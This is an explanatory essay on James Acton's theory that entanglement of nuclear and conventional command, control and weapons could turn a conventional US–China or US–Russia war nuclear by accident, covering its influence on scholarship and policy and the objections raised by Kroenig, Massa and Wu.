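# James Acton's idea of nuclear entanglement, its influence and its critics, from nuclear strategy to AI

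## How Acton argues that a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident

Nuclear entanglement is the intertwining of nuclear forces and their support systems with non-nuclear weapons and operations. It means that a strike intended as purely conventional can damage something the other side needs to control its nuclear weapons. James Acton, a physicist by training who co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that such strikes could turn a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia into a nuclear one, even if neither government wanted that.

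The word "entanglement" predates Acton's work. Acton (2019), in *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?*, traces it to the American political scientist John Steinbruner, who used it in 2000.

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, a September 2018 brief by Acton, Li and Zhao, describes four forms of entanglement. First, some missiles and aircraft are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, reportedly comes in a single version that takes both. Second, nuclear and conventional forces share bases. Some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, and some Chinese missile bases run both nuclear and conventional brigades. Third, some command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) assets are dual-use, meaning they serve both nuclear and conventional operations. C3I includes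 the satellites, radars, links and headquarters through which forces receive warnings and orders. Fourth, non-nuclear weapons (anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional missiles, perhaps cyber weapons) pose a growing threat to nuclear forces and their C3I.

The kind of accident Acton describes is inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act escalates a war although the side that took it neither expected nor intended this. He takes his model case from the Korean War in *Deterrence and Arms Control*, a talk he gave in Tokyo in December 2023. In October 1950, United Nations forces under American leadership deliberately crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The Truman administration thought it was continuing the war on its existing terms, but China's leaders decided to intervene, after two weeks of debate, because they saw the crossing as a major escalation.

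### How a conventional strike reaches nuclear command

Acton (2018) makes the argument most fully in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, an article in *International Security* that concentrates on dual-use C3I assets in space or far from any likely battlefield. Analysts had mostly worried about American strikes on China or Russia. Acton argues that Chinese or Russian conventional strikes on the United States could also escalate to nuclear use, a possibility that had received very little attention since the Cold War.

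Acton first argues that conventional war plans target C3I for good military reasons. American forces depend heavily on satellites to fight, so an opponent gains a lot by disabling those satellites. NATO keeps only limited forces in and around the Baltic states and would have to rush in reinforcements if Russia attacked. Acton thinks the United States would then probably strike deep inside Russia, including at C3I, to buy time for the reinforcements to arrive.

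Many of these targets also have nuclear roles. The US government acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can both detect a nuclear attack and trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles. China and Russia reveal less, but Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack American satellites. In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton (2018) adds that radars in China's air-defence system help protect both its nuclear and its conventional forces.

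Acton calls a strike on a dual-use asset an incidental attack if it is made for conventional reasons but also degrades the victim's nuclear command and control. The attacker may regard the damage to nuclear command and control as a side effect, or may not think about it at all, but the victim still has to deal with it. The United States relies on a fairly small number of highly capable assets, and Acton argues that even limited strikes could undermine its ability to monitor a nuclear attack.

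Why should this be getting worse? Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, an essay for the Nautilus Institute, names four drivers:

- Non-nuclear weapons, including anti-satellite, cyber and high-precision conventional ones, pose a growing threat to C3I of every kind.
- The American nuclear C3I system, and probably the Russian and Chinese ones, rely more and more on dual-use assets.
- Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups.
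- All three countries are developing conventional doctrines that envisage attacks on an enemy's C3I, dual-use assets included.

Acton acknowledges that the evidence for these points is uneven. He makes the point about backups only for the United States, because there is too little public information to judge Russia and China. He thinks it highly likely that any pair of nuclear-armed states would face similar risks, but says he has not done the research to show how severe they would be.

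New weapons can make an asset worth attacking as well as easier to attack. In 2019 only one American ballistic missile early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, seemed likely to play a significant role in defending against conventional missiles. If China or Russia builds conventional missiles with longer ranges, other radars will take on that role and become targets. Russian early-warning satellites may have had no role in conventional war so far, but they would almost inevitably gain one if the United States deployed conventional boost-glide weapons (missiles that glide through the atmosphere at very high speed). Satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of these weapons.

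In a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Acton (2018) judged that the day-to-day likelihood of nuclear use was probably still lower than in the Cold War, though rising.

### Crisis instability

Acton describes three mechanisms by which an incidental attack could lead to nuclear use. One, crisis instability, is familiar from Cold War theory. It affects a state that fears for its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The state comes under use-or-lose pressure, the pressure to use its nuclear weapons before they are destroyed or cut off, even if its fear is unfounded.

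Acton attributes this fear chiefly to China and Russia. Their governments have long worried about an American nuclear first strike, and Acton and his colleagues report a newer worry that the United States might attack their nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A threat to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons might not be credible, and American missile defences might intercept any missiles that survived.

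At the extreme, leaders under this pressure might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into backing down, though Acton considers nuclear threats more likely. Leaders might also disperse their mobile missiles to make them harder to hit. Dispersal looks much the same whether a state is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Almost all Chinese analysts trust China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but many foreign officials do not, so American leaders could mistake a defensive dispersal for the start of a nuclear attack.

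### Misinterpreted warning

The second mechanism, misinterpreted warning, is Acton's own. In it, the victim mistakes a conventionally motivated attack on its C3I for preparation for nuclear use. Here the victim is the United States. American leaders are fairly confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, but after losing part of their C3I, they might fear that a nuclear attack was coming.

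US leaders might then threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, and might later feel bound to carry out the threat. They might launch conventional strikes on the anti-satellite weapons responsible, perhaps far inside China or Russia. Or they might use nuclear weapons, most likely in a limited strike. Acton thinks the milder responses are more likely, but he points out that the Trump administration explicitly threatened in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to consider using nuclear weapons after non-nuclear attacks on nuclear C3I.

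### The damage-limitation window

Acton's other new mechanism doesn't require anyone to believe that a nuclear attack is coming. It starts from damage limitation, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, backed by missile defence, to reduce the harm suffered in a nuclear war. This remains American policy. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) describes war plans that include preemptive strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leadership.

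A damage-limitation operation would need excellent C3I to find mobile missiles and to cue interceptors with early-warning data. If an enemy began to wear these systems down during a conventional war, or merely appeared about to, American leaders could worry that they would no longer be able to limit the damage if the war turned nuclear a week later. This would be a reason to act immediately. The possible responses are much the same as for a misinterpreted warning. This mechanism requires only that leaders be reluctant to give up the option of damage limitation. As Acton later stressed in a preface to the article, damage limitation need not actually work.

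### A satellite and a radar

In Acton's standard example, Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American defences are stopping too many of Russia's conventional missiles. Russian commanders therefore disable an American early-warning satellite that helps those defences detect incoming missiles. China might do the same to get its regional missiles through.

Crisis instability plays little part in this case, because losing the satellite would not make American leaders think that Russia could disarm them, though Acton and colleagues acknowledge that this might change if the links to American nuclear forces became vulnerable. Misinterpreted warning is the more serious danger. The satellite also helps to defend the American homeland against a small nuclear strike, so a Russian government planning such a strike would want to disable it. American leaders would find it very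 hard to tell the two motives apart.

Even if intelligence officials persuaded the president that Russia was not planning to use nuclear weapons, the damage-limitation window would still matter, because the United States would have lost some of its ability to cue missile defences and further attacks could weaken that ability further. The president might order strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia. If American forces had previously avoided deep strikes to keep the war limited, Russian leaders would see these strikes as a dramatic widening of the war, in response to what their own commanders had regarded as a step in the missile battle over Europe.

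Acton considers crisis instability the most likely pathway to nuclear escalation when the United States is the attacker. For example, the United States might attack a Russian early-warning radar to protect its own satellites, because the radar tracks satellites and could guide attacks on them. Russia would lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and its leaders already suspect that the United States would like to be able to disarm them. They might misread the motive for the strike, but Acton treats the case as crisis instability because they would conclude that their deterrent was in danger. Russia might then put bombers on alert, disperse mobile missiles or issue nuclear threats. If it had also lost early-warning satellites, it might begin the sequence for launching its intercontinental missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice.

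Russia could in principle face a damage-limitation window too. Acton (2020) notes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that Russian doctrine is believed to include a similar idea. But Russia's fear of being disarmed would probably come first.

### When spying looks like an attack

Hacking makes motives even harder to judge. A state in a crisis may want to spy on its opponent's nuclear networks for an entirely defensive reason, to find out whether the opponent is preparing to use nuclear weapons. But if the opponent discovers the intrusion, it may mistake the espionage for a destructive attack.

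Acton gives two reasons why the mistake would be easy to make. First, working out what a piece of malicious code does takes time, possibly more than leaders have in a fast-moving war. Second, even if analysts establish that the code can only collect data, an attacker could use the same weakness to insert something destructive until it is found and fixed. Espionage can also alarm a state that identifies it correctly, because stolen data might reveal where mobile missiles are. A state that finds an intruder in its network knows for certain that a defence has failed, whereas it rarely knows whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

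The consequences would again depend on which country was targeted. Chinese or Russian leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disable their deterrents, whereas American leaders would be more likely to suspect that their adversary was preparing to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how worried Russian experts are. Three of them, including a former general in the country's missile forces, wrote that Russia's isolated nuclear command systems were in all probability not vulnerable to cyberattack, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

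Malicious code can also spread by mistake from a conventional network into a nuclear one, or come from somebody outside the conflict. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials found that hackers had entered military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton uses the episode to argue that cyber operations have made catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two states, more plausible than it was in the Cold War, though the third party would start it by mistake rather than on purpose.

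### Confusion before launch

Dual-capable weapons raise a related problem because an observer may not know whether a missile or aircraft is carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) argues that this confusion is probably more dangerous before launch than after it. Most of the debate had been about missiles already in flight, such as whether Russia would mistake an incoming conventional cruise missile for a nuclear one and fire back.

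His main reason is that leaders have more time to act before a launch than after one. Once a missile is in the air, they have minutes and essentially two choices, to wait or to launch a nuclear response, and Acton thinks they would probably wait. Before launch, the confusion can last for weeks, which leaves time for alerts, threats and conventional strikes. Leaders are more likely to take these steps because they are less extreme than a nuclear launch.

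A false negative, in which a state mistakes a nuclear weapon for a conventional one, is also more dangerous before launch than after. Before launch, it can lead a state to miss a nuclear signal or to attack forces it would otherwise have left alone. Once the weapon is flying, the mistake adds little danger because a nuclear attack is already under way. Acton's third reason is that only Russia and the United States can order a nuclear response before incoming warheads explode, whereas any nuclear-armed state could misjudge weapons it sees its opponent deploying.

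Both errors have happened before. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, and the US military drew up plans to invade the island on that basis.

The opposite error, a false positive, contributed to the American nuclear alert of October 1973, near the end of the Yom Kippur War. The alert is usually explained as a warning to the Soviet Union not to send troops to Egypt, and Acton accepts that this was part of the reason. But American intelligence had also detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, and the CIA told President Nixon that the ship was probably carrying nuclear warheads. The agency began to back away from that view within days, and later tests showed that the detector often registered radiation that was not there. The alert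 may have led the Soviet Union to begin one of its own. In this case a government took a nuclear step partly because of weapons that were probably never there, but the case is only indirect evidence about dual-capable missiles, since a bad sensor caused the error and the alerts stopped well short of nuclear use.

Acton concedes that a false positive might instead make the other side more cautious. He also says the likelihood of escalation from this kind of confusion is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate. He bases his case for action on how bad the outcome would be.

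### Remedies

Acton would start with measures that each state can take alone, because relations among the three governments have been too poor for much joint action. The simplest is to make leaders and commanders aware that attacks can be misread. A president who knows that an attack on a satellite may have a conventional purpose has a reason to hold back, and a commander may look for another target if he knows that the enemy could misread a strike on a radar.

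Acton writes that in the Pentagon the problem of escalation tends to fall "between the bureaucratic cracks". He would make a senior official responsible for it, probably the under secretary of defense for policy, who already reviews war plans. That official would make sure that escalation risks were considered in decisions about what to buy, how to plan and how to manage a crisis. Acton wants the president to decide whether to conduct cyber operations against another country's nuclear systems, and to have at least one alternative that leaves those systems alone.

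Acton is less sure which hardware design would be best. The United States could build C3I assets reserved for nuclear use or spread the work across many cheaper ones, but each option has drawbacks. Full disentanglement looks unlikely in any case, because Russia would struggle to pay for it and China may find that mixing its nuclear and conventional forces helps deter American attacks on the conventional ones.

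*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) sets out nine practical measures, including a keep-out zone, which bears most directly on the satellite example. Most of the important warning and communication satellites orbit about 22,500 miles above the equator, where the main threat comes from other spacecraft that can manoeuvre close and attack. In *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, 2021), Acton and Thomas MacDonald propose that China, Russia and the United States agree to keep their spacecraft at least 430 miles from one another's high-altitude satellites, with 24 hours' notice of any exception. An attacker could ignore the rule, but it would have to cross the zone first, and the owner could use that time to move the satellite. The zone would also make an innocent manoeuvre less likely to look like the start of an attack.

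By 2023 Acton was proposing this idea alongside advance notice of missile tests and space launches, though he said both measures would have modest effects and be hard to negotiate. He doubted whether China wanted to reduce the risk at all. Chinese officials had reportedly compared American proposals for "guardrails" to giving a speeding driver a seatbelt. The prospects with Russia have not improved since then, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

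## How the idea spread through nuclear scholarship and US policy discussion

Scholars were studying how a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident more than thirty years before Acton's 2018 article. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, did much of the early work. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) looked at NATO's northern flank and warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders to decisions they did not want to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) developed the argument at book length for land, sea and air warfare in 1980s Europe. He argued that ordinary conventional operations can create pressure to escalate by themselves, without a freak accident or a leader who prefers nuclear war.

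Acton thinks entanglement was a smaller problem during the Cold War. Brown, in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, quotes him as saying that the nuclear and non-nuclear domains were then "largely distinct". Most missiles and aircraft carried either nuclear or non-nuclear weapons, not both, and most threats to nuclear weapons came from other nuclear weapons. The main exception he gives is the American attack submarines that hunted Soviet nuclear-armed submarines in the Arctic.

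Later work focused on China. Thomas Christensen, another American political scientist, asked in a 2012 article how a secure Chinese second-strike capability would affect a conventional conflict with the United States. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, explains that Christensen chose between two Cold War theories. The first holds that a stable nuclear balance frees both sides to fight conventionally without fearing escalation. The second, from Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, holds that the fear remains and that the weaker but more determined side can exploit it to make the stronger side back down. Christensen thought the second theory described Chinese strategy better, which would make a crisis more dangerous.

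Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, objected that Christensen had relied on a single 2004 book from China's missile force, which carries out nuclear strategy but does not set it. But he accepted that American forces might hit Chinese nuclear weapons or their command systems unintentionally, because China's nuclear and conventional forces could be hard to tell apart. He warned against exaggerating the danger, partly because he trusted American intelligence to distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles.

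Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) came closest to Acton's argument. Talmadge builds on Posen to ask how an American conventional campaign in a war over Taiwan might threaten China's nuclear forces. Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, lists the four kinds of target Talmadge considers: nuclear weapons and their components, the platforms that deliver them, conventional forces that support them, and information networks. Talmadge finds that the campaign would probably not threaten China's land-based intercontinental missiles directly. The danger is that Chinese leaders might believe otherwise and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

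Leveringhaus praises the military analysis but finds the treatment of beliefs thin, even though the conclusion depends on those beliefs. The evidence for them comes from Chinese strategists rather than current leaders. The historical case, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, dates from the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, when China had possessed nuclear weapons for only five years.

Talmadge had worried about C3I before Acton did, and had counted information networks among the targets. In his 2018 article, Acton shifted attention to assets far from the fighting and to attacks on American assets. Talmadge had argued that leaders might escalate because they fear for their deterrent. That explanation did not fit the United States well, so Acton added two others, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

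### Russian and Chinese views

A year before that article, Acton edited *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume by Russian and Chinese specialists that drew on anonymous conversations with officials, military officers and analysts. The debate had been almost exclusively American and mostly about a war with China. Acton considered this a serious weakness because escalation depends so much on how each side perceives the other.

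The Russian authors are Alexey Arbatov, the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov. They think Moscow underestimates the danger because Russian strategists assume that governments use force rationally and so would not start a nuclear war that would devastate everyone. The authors argue that a war between great powers can grow out of a chain of moves that each side regards as defensive. They think only luck prevented a catastrophe at several points in the Cuban missile crisis.

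They see a particular danger in the Russian concept of an "air-space war", a long campaign of NATO air and missile strikes like the one against Yugoslavia in 1999. In 2011 Russia assigned about a fifth of its armaments programme to air-space defence, yet the concept's theorists do not say whether such a war would be nuclear or conventional. Many of them accept that Russia could not stop every strike and might have to use a few nuclear weapons to make NATO back down.

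NATO strikes on shared bases could also destroy Russian nuclear forces by mistake. The authors attribute the sharing to cost and administrative convenience, not to a plan to shield the conventional forces. They doubt that the United States has the means or plans for an air-space war, but if Russian leaders expect one, they could mistake a more limited campaign for its beginning.

New weapons could make such mistakes harder to catch. Ground-based radars would detect a boost-glide weapon too late for Russia to launch its missiles before the weapon arrived, so Russia would have to decide whether to launch based on satellite warning alone.

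Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, also consider the risk real and growing. Some Chinese experts favour attacking American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan. They expect the United States to understand that the purpose is conventional, since China could not hope to disarm its opponent. Zhao and Li point out that American leaders might instead fear a small nuclear strike meant to frighten them. Acton analysed essentially the same danger the following year as misinterpreted warning.

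Losing early-warning satellites would also make false alarms harder to correct. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and operators took it for a possible American missile. Many analysts believe Russia recognised the mistake because its satellites were working.

Underwater drones create a similar ambiguity. A drone near a Chinese submarine base might be tracking attack submarines or the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and China would struggle to tell which. When China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, Chinese reports implied that the seizure was meant to protect its missile submarines.

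The two governments may even disagree about what a weapon is for. The United States says it put the THAAD missile-defence system in South Korea to counter North Korea. Chinese experts believe its radar could help defeat China's nuclear missiles, and some retired officers argue for attacking it if war breaks out. China would see such an attack as restoring its deterrent, but American leaders do not think THAAD threatens that deterrent and would probably see the attack as extremely provocative.

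Zhao and Li nevertheless judge the risk somewhat less serious than many foreign experts do. They take China's no-first-use pledge more seriously, and note that only the top political leaders can order nuclear use, probably as a group. Chinese commanders also tend to avoid bold action without clear orders. Most of the Chinese experts they interviewed doubted that anti-satellite weapons would bring a decisive advantage, so China may be less inclined to attack satellites than American officials assume. But this restraint helps only if those officials know about it. If they expect an attack, they might misread movements of anti-satellite weapons and strike first.

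Leveringhaus's criticism of Talmadge applies here too, because interviews with experts do not show what China's leaders would think in a war. Zhao and Li themselves say that secrecy keeps many Chinese experts from knowing how the country's nuclear forces operate.

Acton's main conclusion from the two chapters is that inadvertent escalation becomes more likely when leaders believe it is improbable. Such leaders do less to prevent it in peacetime, and in a war they are more inclined to assume the worst about ambiguous events. *Dangerous Confidence?*, a 2019 study of Chinese views, describes a related problem in China and the United States. Chinese strategists are confident that a war between the two countries would not go nuclear. Americans worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use could remain limited. Together, these beliefs could push a war rapidly towards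 unlimited nuclear use.

### What later researchers took from Acton

Acton's influence is easiest to see in On the Radar, a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the project's report, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues examine how better surveillance could make a crisis more dangerous. They describe three pathways to escalation. One is provocation, when surveillance looks like preparation for an attack, and another is information complexity, when leaders cannot make sense of all the data they receive. The third is entanglement, and they cite Acton's article for all three of his mechanisms.

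Hersman and colleagues also extend Acton's concern about cyber espionage to surveillance in general, including conventional sensors that unintentionally collect information about nuclear forces. They expect more conventional systems to acquire nuclear roles. Hypersonic and cruise missiles can evade traditional early-warning systems, so the United States may have to rely on conventional sensors to detect a nuclear attack. An enemy that destroyed one of those sensors to gain an advantage in a conventional war would then also weaken US warning of a nuclear attack.

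The history of US early-warning and communications systems supports Acton's claim that dual-use assets have become more common. Until the 1980s, the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear missile launches. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders used strategic systems to fight a conventional war, and the United States later stopped using several communications systems that had served only nuclear forces.

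The team also ran eight tabletop exercises in 2019 about crises with China and North Korea. Participants had to choose surveillance technologies from a menu, and they faced a trade-off because some of the most informative options were also highly intrusive. The exercises could not measure how often a real crisis would escalate.

Other researchers cite Acton more briefly. In a study for US Strategic Command, Peczeli and Bahney (2021) refer to both the 2017 volume and the 2018 article. Critics of the entanglement argument, in a paper published by the Atlantic Council (2021), another Washington think tank, still list his article among the most important contributions to the subject, alongside work by Posen and Talmadge.

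### The threat in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review

The Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, in February 2018, months before Acton's *International Security* article appeared. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) objected to the review's threat that the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear C3I. To his knowledge, the United States had never made this threat explicitly before.

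Acton agreed that the systems were vulnerable. Once the United States retired its older satellites, it would have just six for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, with a few other assets as backup. In 2014 General William Shelton, a senior commander of American space forces, had said that losing even one early-warning satellite could leave the country unable to watch continuously for every possible launch.

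Many of these systems are dual-use, so Russia or China might attack them for conventional reasons. Acton wrote that the threat would have some logic if the systems served only nuclear forces, because an enemy would then have little reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear war. An attack on a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, but a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions of people.

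He concluded that Moscow and Beijing might not believe the threat and might attack anyway. The president would then have to carry out the threat or cast doubt on other American nuclear threats. A defender of the policy could reply, following Schelling, that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation might deter an attack, but that would not help a president once deterrence had failed.

Acton preferred to make the system harder to disable. He proposed placing perhaps 20 or 30 small early-warning sensors on satellites with other missions, as the United States had done with AFSATCOM, a Cold War communications system. The network would be less capable than a few sophisticated satellites, but it could survive many more attacks. Building separate nuclear and conventional systems would be expensive and might not work, because a warning system may be unable to determine whether an incoming dual-capable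 missile carries a nuclear warhead.

### Congress and the Pentagon

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress asked the under secretary of defense for policy to report on how the Pentagon made sure that its decisions took account of the risk of inadvertent escalation. Acton would probably put the same official in charge of the problem, but this does not prove that he influenced the request. Talmadge (2021) independently made a related case in testimony to a congressional commission, drawing on her own earlier work to discuss scenarios for Chinese nuclear use.

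The Pentagon titled its reply "Managing Risks of Nuclear Escalation". In *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, Panda and Acton pointed out in 2020 that the title left out the word "inadvertent". They said the Pentagon had concentrated on the danger that Russia, China or North Korea might underestimate American resolve or capabilities. They accepted that this danger was real but thought officials had neglected the opposite one, that an enemy might overestimate how ambitious American war aims were.

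Panda and Acton give the example of a war in Korea. American war plans aim to cut an enemy's leaders off from their forces. Kim Jong Un could mistake this for an attempt to overthrow him and use nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Panda and Acton wanted planners to consider such misunderstandings when they bought weapons, prepared for war and managed crises. They also wanted the Pentagon to work out how the United States could credibly signal restraint. In their view, the risk of unintended nuclear escalation is lowest when each side is confident that its own nuclear forces would survive.

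They did find some evidence that the Pentagon was becoming more aware of the problem. In its 2019 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon acknowledged for the first time that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could unintentionally weaken Chinese nuclear command and create use-or-lose pressure. The report did not name the "adversary" that might carry out such attacks, although the obvious candidate was the United States. It gave no guidance for American war planning, which was outside its remit.

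## Objections about how likely escalation is, and Acton's answers

Six months after Panda and Acton urged the Pentagon to think harder about inadvertent escalation, Kroenig and Massa, two scholars at the Atlantic Council, published *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021). They accept that nuclear and conventional systems overlap but deny that the overlap creates a significant risk of nuclear war. They conclude that the United States can keep building dual-capable weapons and planning attacks on those of its enemies.

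A search found no direct reply from Acton to this paper or to a later one by Wu Riqiang. One can only infer his answers from his other writings, most of which came before these papers.

### Why would anyone fire first?

Kroenig and Massa complain that writers on entanglement, Acton among them, refer to escalation "spirals" without explaining why a leader would order a nuclear strike. The only explanation they find is use-or-lose pressure, and they think it rests on a false dilemma. A government that fears for its nuclear weapons has choices besides firing them and losing them. It can surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, or attack satellites and computer networks. It can also send submarines to sea, move its mobile missiles, or put its forces on alert and make veiled threats, hoping the other side will back down.

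Kroenig and Massa argue that firing first would invite the attack the government was trying to avoid, because the United States could absorb a nuclear strike and still reply with a devastating one. A small strike meant to frighten Washington would not help a state with vulnerable forces either, because it works mainly by threatening worse to come, and the American reply might destroy the attacker's remaining forces. They also see a contradiction with ordinary deterrence theory. If a secure second-strike capability reliably deters nuclear attack, they see no reason why it would stop doing so once the other side's weapons were in danger.

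They then consider the choices particular leaders would face. If American strikes were wearing down China's nuclear forces during a war, they argue, China's leaders would do better to hide their missiles in tunnels than to start a nuclear exchange. Chinese missile units do not routinely hold nuclear warheads, which the Central Military Commission keeps under tight control, and in 2021 China had no robust early-warning system. Kim Jong Un would face a similar choice if an American bomber flew near North Korea. The flight would almost certainly not be the start of a disarming strike, whereas a North Korean nuclear launch could end his government. Russian bombers regularly patrol near the United States, and no serious Western analyst would advise a president to respond with nuclear weapons.

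Acton would probably agree with much of this, because the alerts, threats and missile movements that Kroenig and Massa list as alternatives to nuclear use are the responses he considers most likely. But Kroenig and Massa treat these steps as ways out of the dilemma, while Acton worries that the other side will take them for preparations to attack. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly cause an accident, but they regard this as a narrower problem.

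Acton also told Brown that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could give leaders an incentive to fire first. Kroenig and Massa's objection is strongest here, because a leader who expects to lose his arsenal has little left to threaten with after a small first strike. They accept that a leader facing invasion, with nothing left to lose, might use nuclear weapons, but they consider that a different theory.

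Kroenig and Massa's argument is much weaker against misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window. They mention neither, although they cite the article that introduced both. Neither mechanism requires a state to fear being disarmed, or its leaders to be irrational. Kroenig and Massa joke that an irrational leader might launch a nuclear attack "because it is Tuesday", but Acton's cases depend on bad information, as the 1973 alert partly did.

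One could still object that the damage-limitation window makes no sense if damage limitation would not work. Acton addressed a version of this objection, without naming a critic, in the preface he added to his 2018 article. He agrees that the United States could not deprive China or Russia of a second-strike capability, and that attempts at damage limitation would almost certainly be ineffective. But he argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would probably go. This answer preserves the mechanism but makes it depend on what a future president knows and believes.

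### Six minutes

Kroenig and Massa's practical objection is that a defender would have little or no time to launch a nuclear strike in response to dual-capable aircraft or missiles before they reached their target. If a bomber flies at 1,000 kilometres an hour and a radar detects it 100 kilometres away, the defender has about six minutes to identify it, inform its leaders, decide on a nuclear strike, transmit the order and launch. Many American aircraft and cruise missiles are stealthy, so the defender might get no warning at all. Most early-warning systems also cannot tell a dual-capable aircraft from a purely conventional one. If no nuclear explosion has followed once the six minutes are up, the defender can call off any retaliation.

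Acton had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, which is partly why he worries more about confusion before launch. The six-minute calculation does not apply to that period or, especially, to attacks on C3I. A satellite disabled in an attack stays out of action, so leaders may have days to draw the wrong conclusion from its loss.

### Does entanglement make leaders more careful?

Kroenig and Massa also suggest that entanglement could make nuclear war less likely. Dual-capable missiles, such as China's large force of DF-26s and DF-21s, make a disarming strike harder because they give an attacker more targets to destroy. A state that is losing its nuclear forces might sue for peace. And if leaders believe that attacking dual-use systems is dangerous, they may avoid doing so.

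Acton and his co-authors had already accepted that China may benefit in this way from mixing its forces. But this deterrence works only if the attacker takes the danger seriously, and Kroenig and Massa advise the United States not to. They want Washington to tell its adversaries to expect attacks on dual-capable weapons and nuclear command systems in any major conventional war. A government that expects a strike on its radars has less reason to see a nuclear motive behind it, so the announcement might reduce misinterpreted warning, but it would not restore the warning capability lost in the strike.

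Their paper warns most strongly that, if policymakers believed the theory, the United States might have to hold back most of its bombers, fighters and cruise missiles, and give sanctuary to a large share of Russian and Chinese forces. Acton's main proposals are far more modest. Under one, a senior official would review war plans for escalation risks but could still approve a strike on a dual-use radar. His proposed keep-out zones come closest to a sanctuary, but they cover only high-altitude satellites and would bind all three countries.

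Kroenig and Massa do agree with Acton that the United States should make its satellites and command systems harder to disable. They doubt that it can rely on nuclear threats to deter attacks on those systems, as the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review tried to do.

### What the historical cases can show

Kroenig and Massa's main objection is that dual-capable weapons have been in use since 1945 without ever causing nuclear escalation. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American B-29 and B-45 bombers while American leaders were making nuclear threats. In the 1950s, bombers converted for photography flew over the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters sometimes shot them down. Soviet leaders could not have known whether the planes carried nuclear weapons, but they did not respond with nuclear weapons.

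India bombed Pakistani positions with nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 aircraft during the Kargil conflict of 1999, and used Mirages again in 2002 and 2019. According to Indian sources, Pakistan also sent nuclear-capable aircraft in 2019. Neither government mistook the other's planes for the start of a nuclear attack.

The 1991 Gulf War is their only case that bears directly on command systems. The United States and its allies destroyed Iraq's command and control, perhaps more completely than any other country's in modern warfare. Iraq had no nuclear weapons but did have chemical ones. Saddam Hussein did not use them, even when bombs hit command posts in Baghdad and the United States attacked with B-52s and Tomahawk missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads.

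These cases count against the idea that leaders panic whenever a nuclear-capable aircraft appears, but they provide little evidence about attacks on C3I. Most of them concern aircraft and missiles, and Iraq faced three nuclear powers that had threatened retaliation if it used chemical weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a comparable attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state.

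The cases are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If Korea, the Gulf War and the three India-Pakistan clashes had each carried a one-in-ten chance of escalation, there would still have been about a 59% chance that none of them escalated. Kroenig and Massa also count only the use of nuclear weapons, which leaves out the alerts and threats that Acton treats as steps towards it.

### Wu's lower estimate for China

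Wu (2021), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, also finds the danger small, but says both sides must take precautions and show restraint in their planning and operations to keep it that way. He examines three ways in which a major conventional war between the two countries might turn nuclear: use-or-lose pressure, an unauthorised or accidental launch, and damage limitation. He judges the risk "extremely low" after considering how well China's nuclear forces would survive and how its nuclear command system works.

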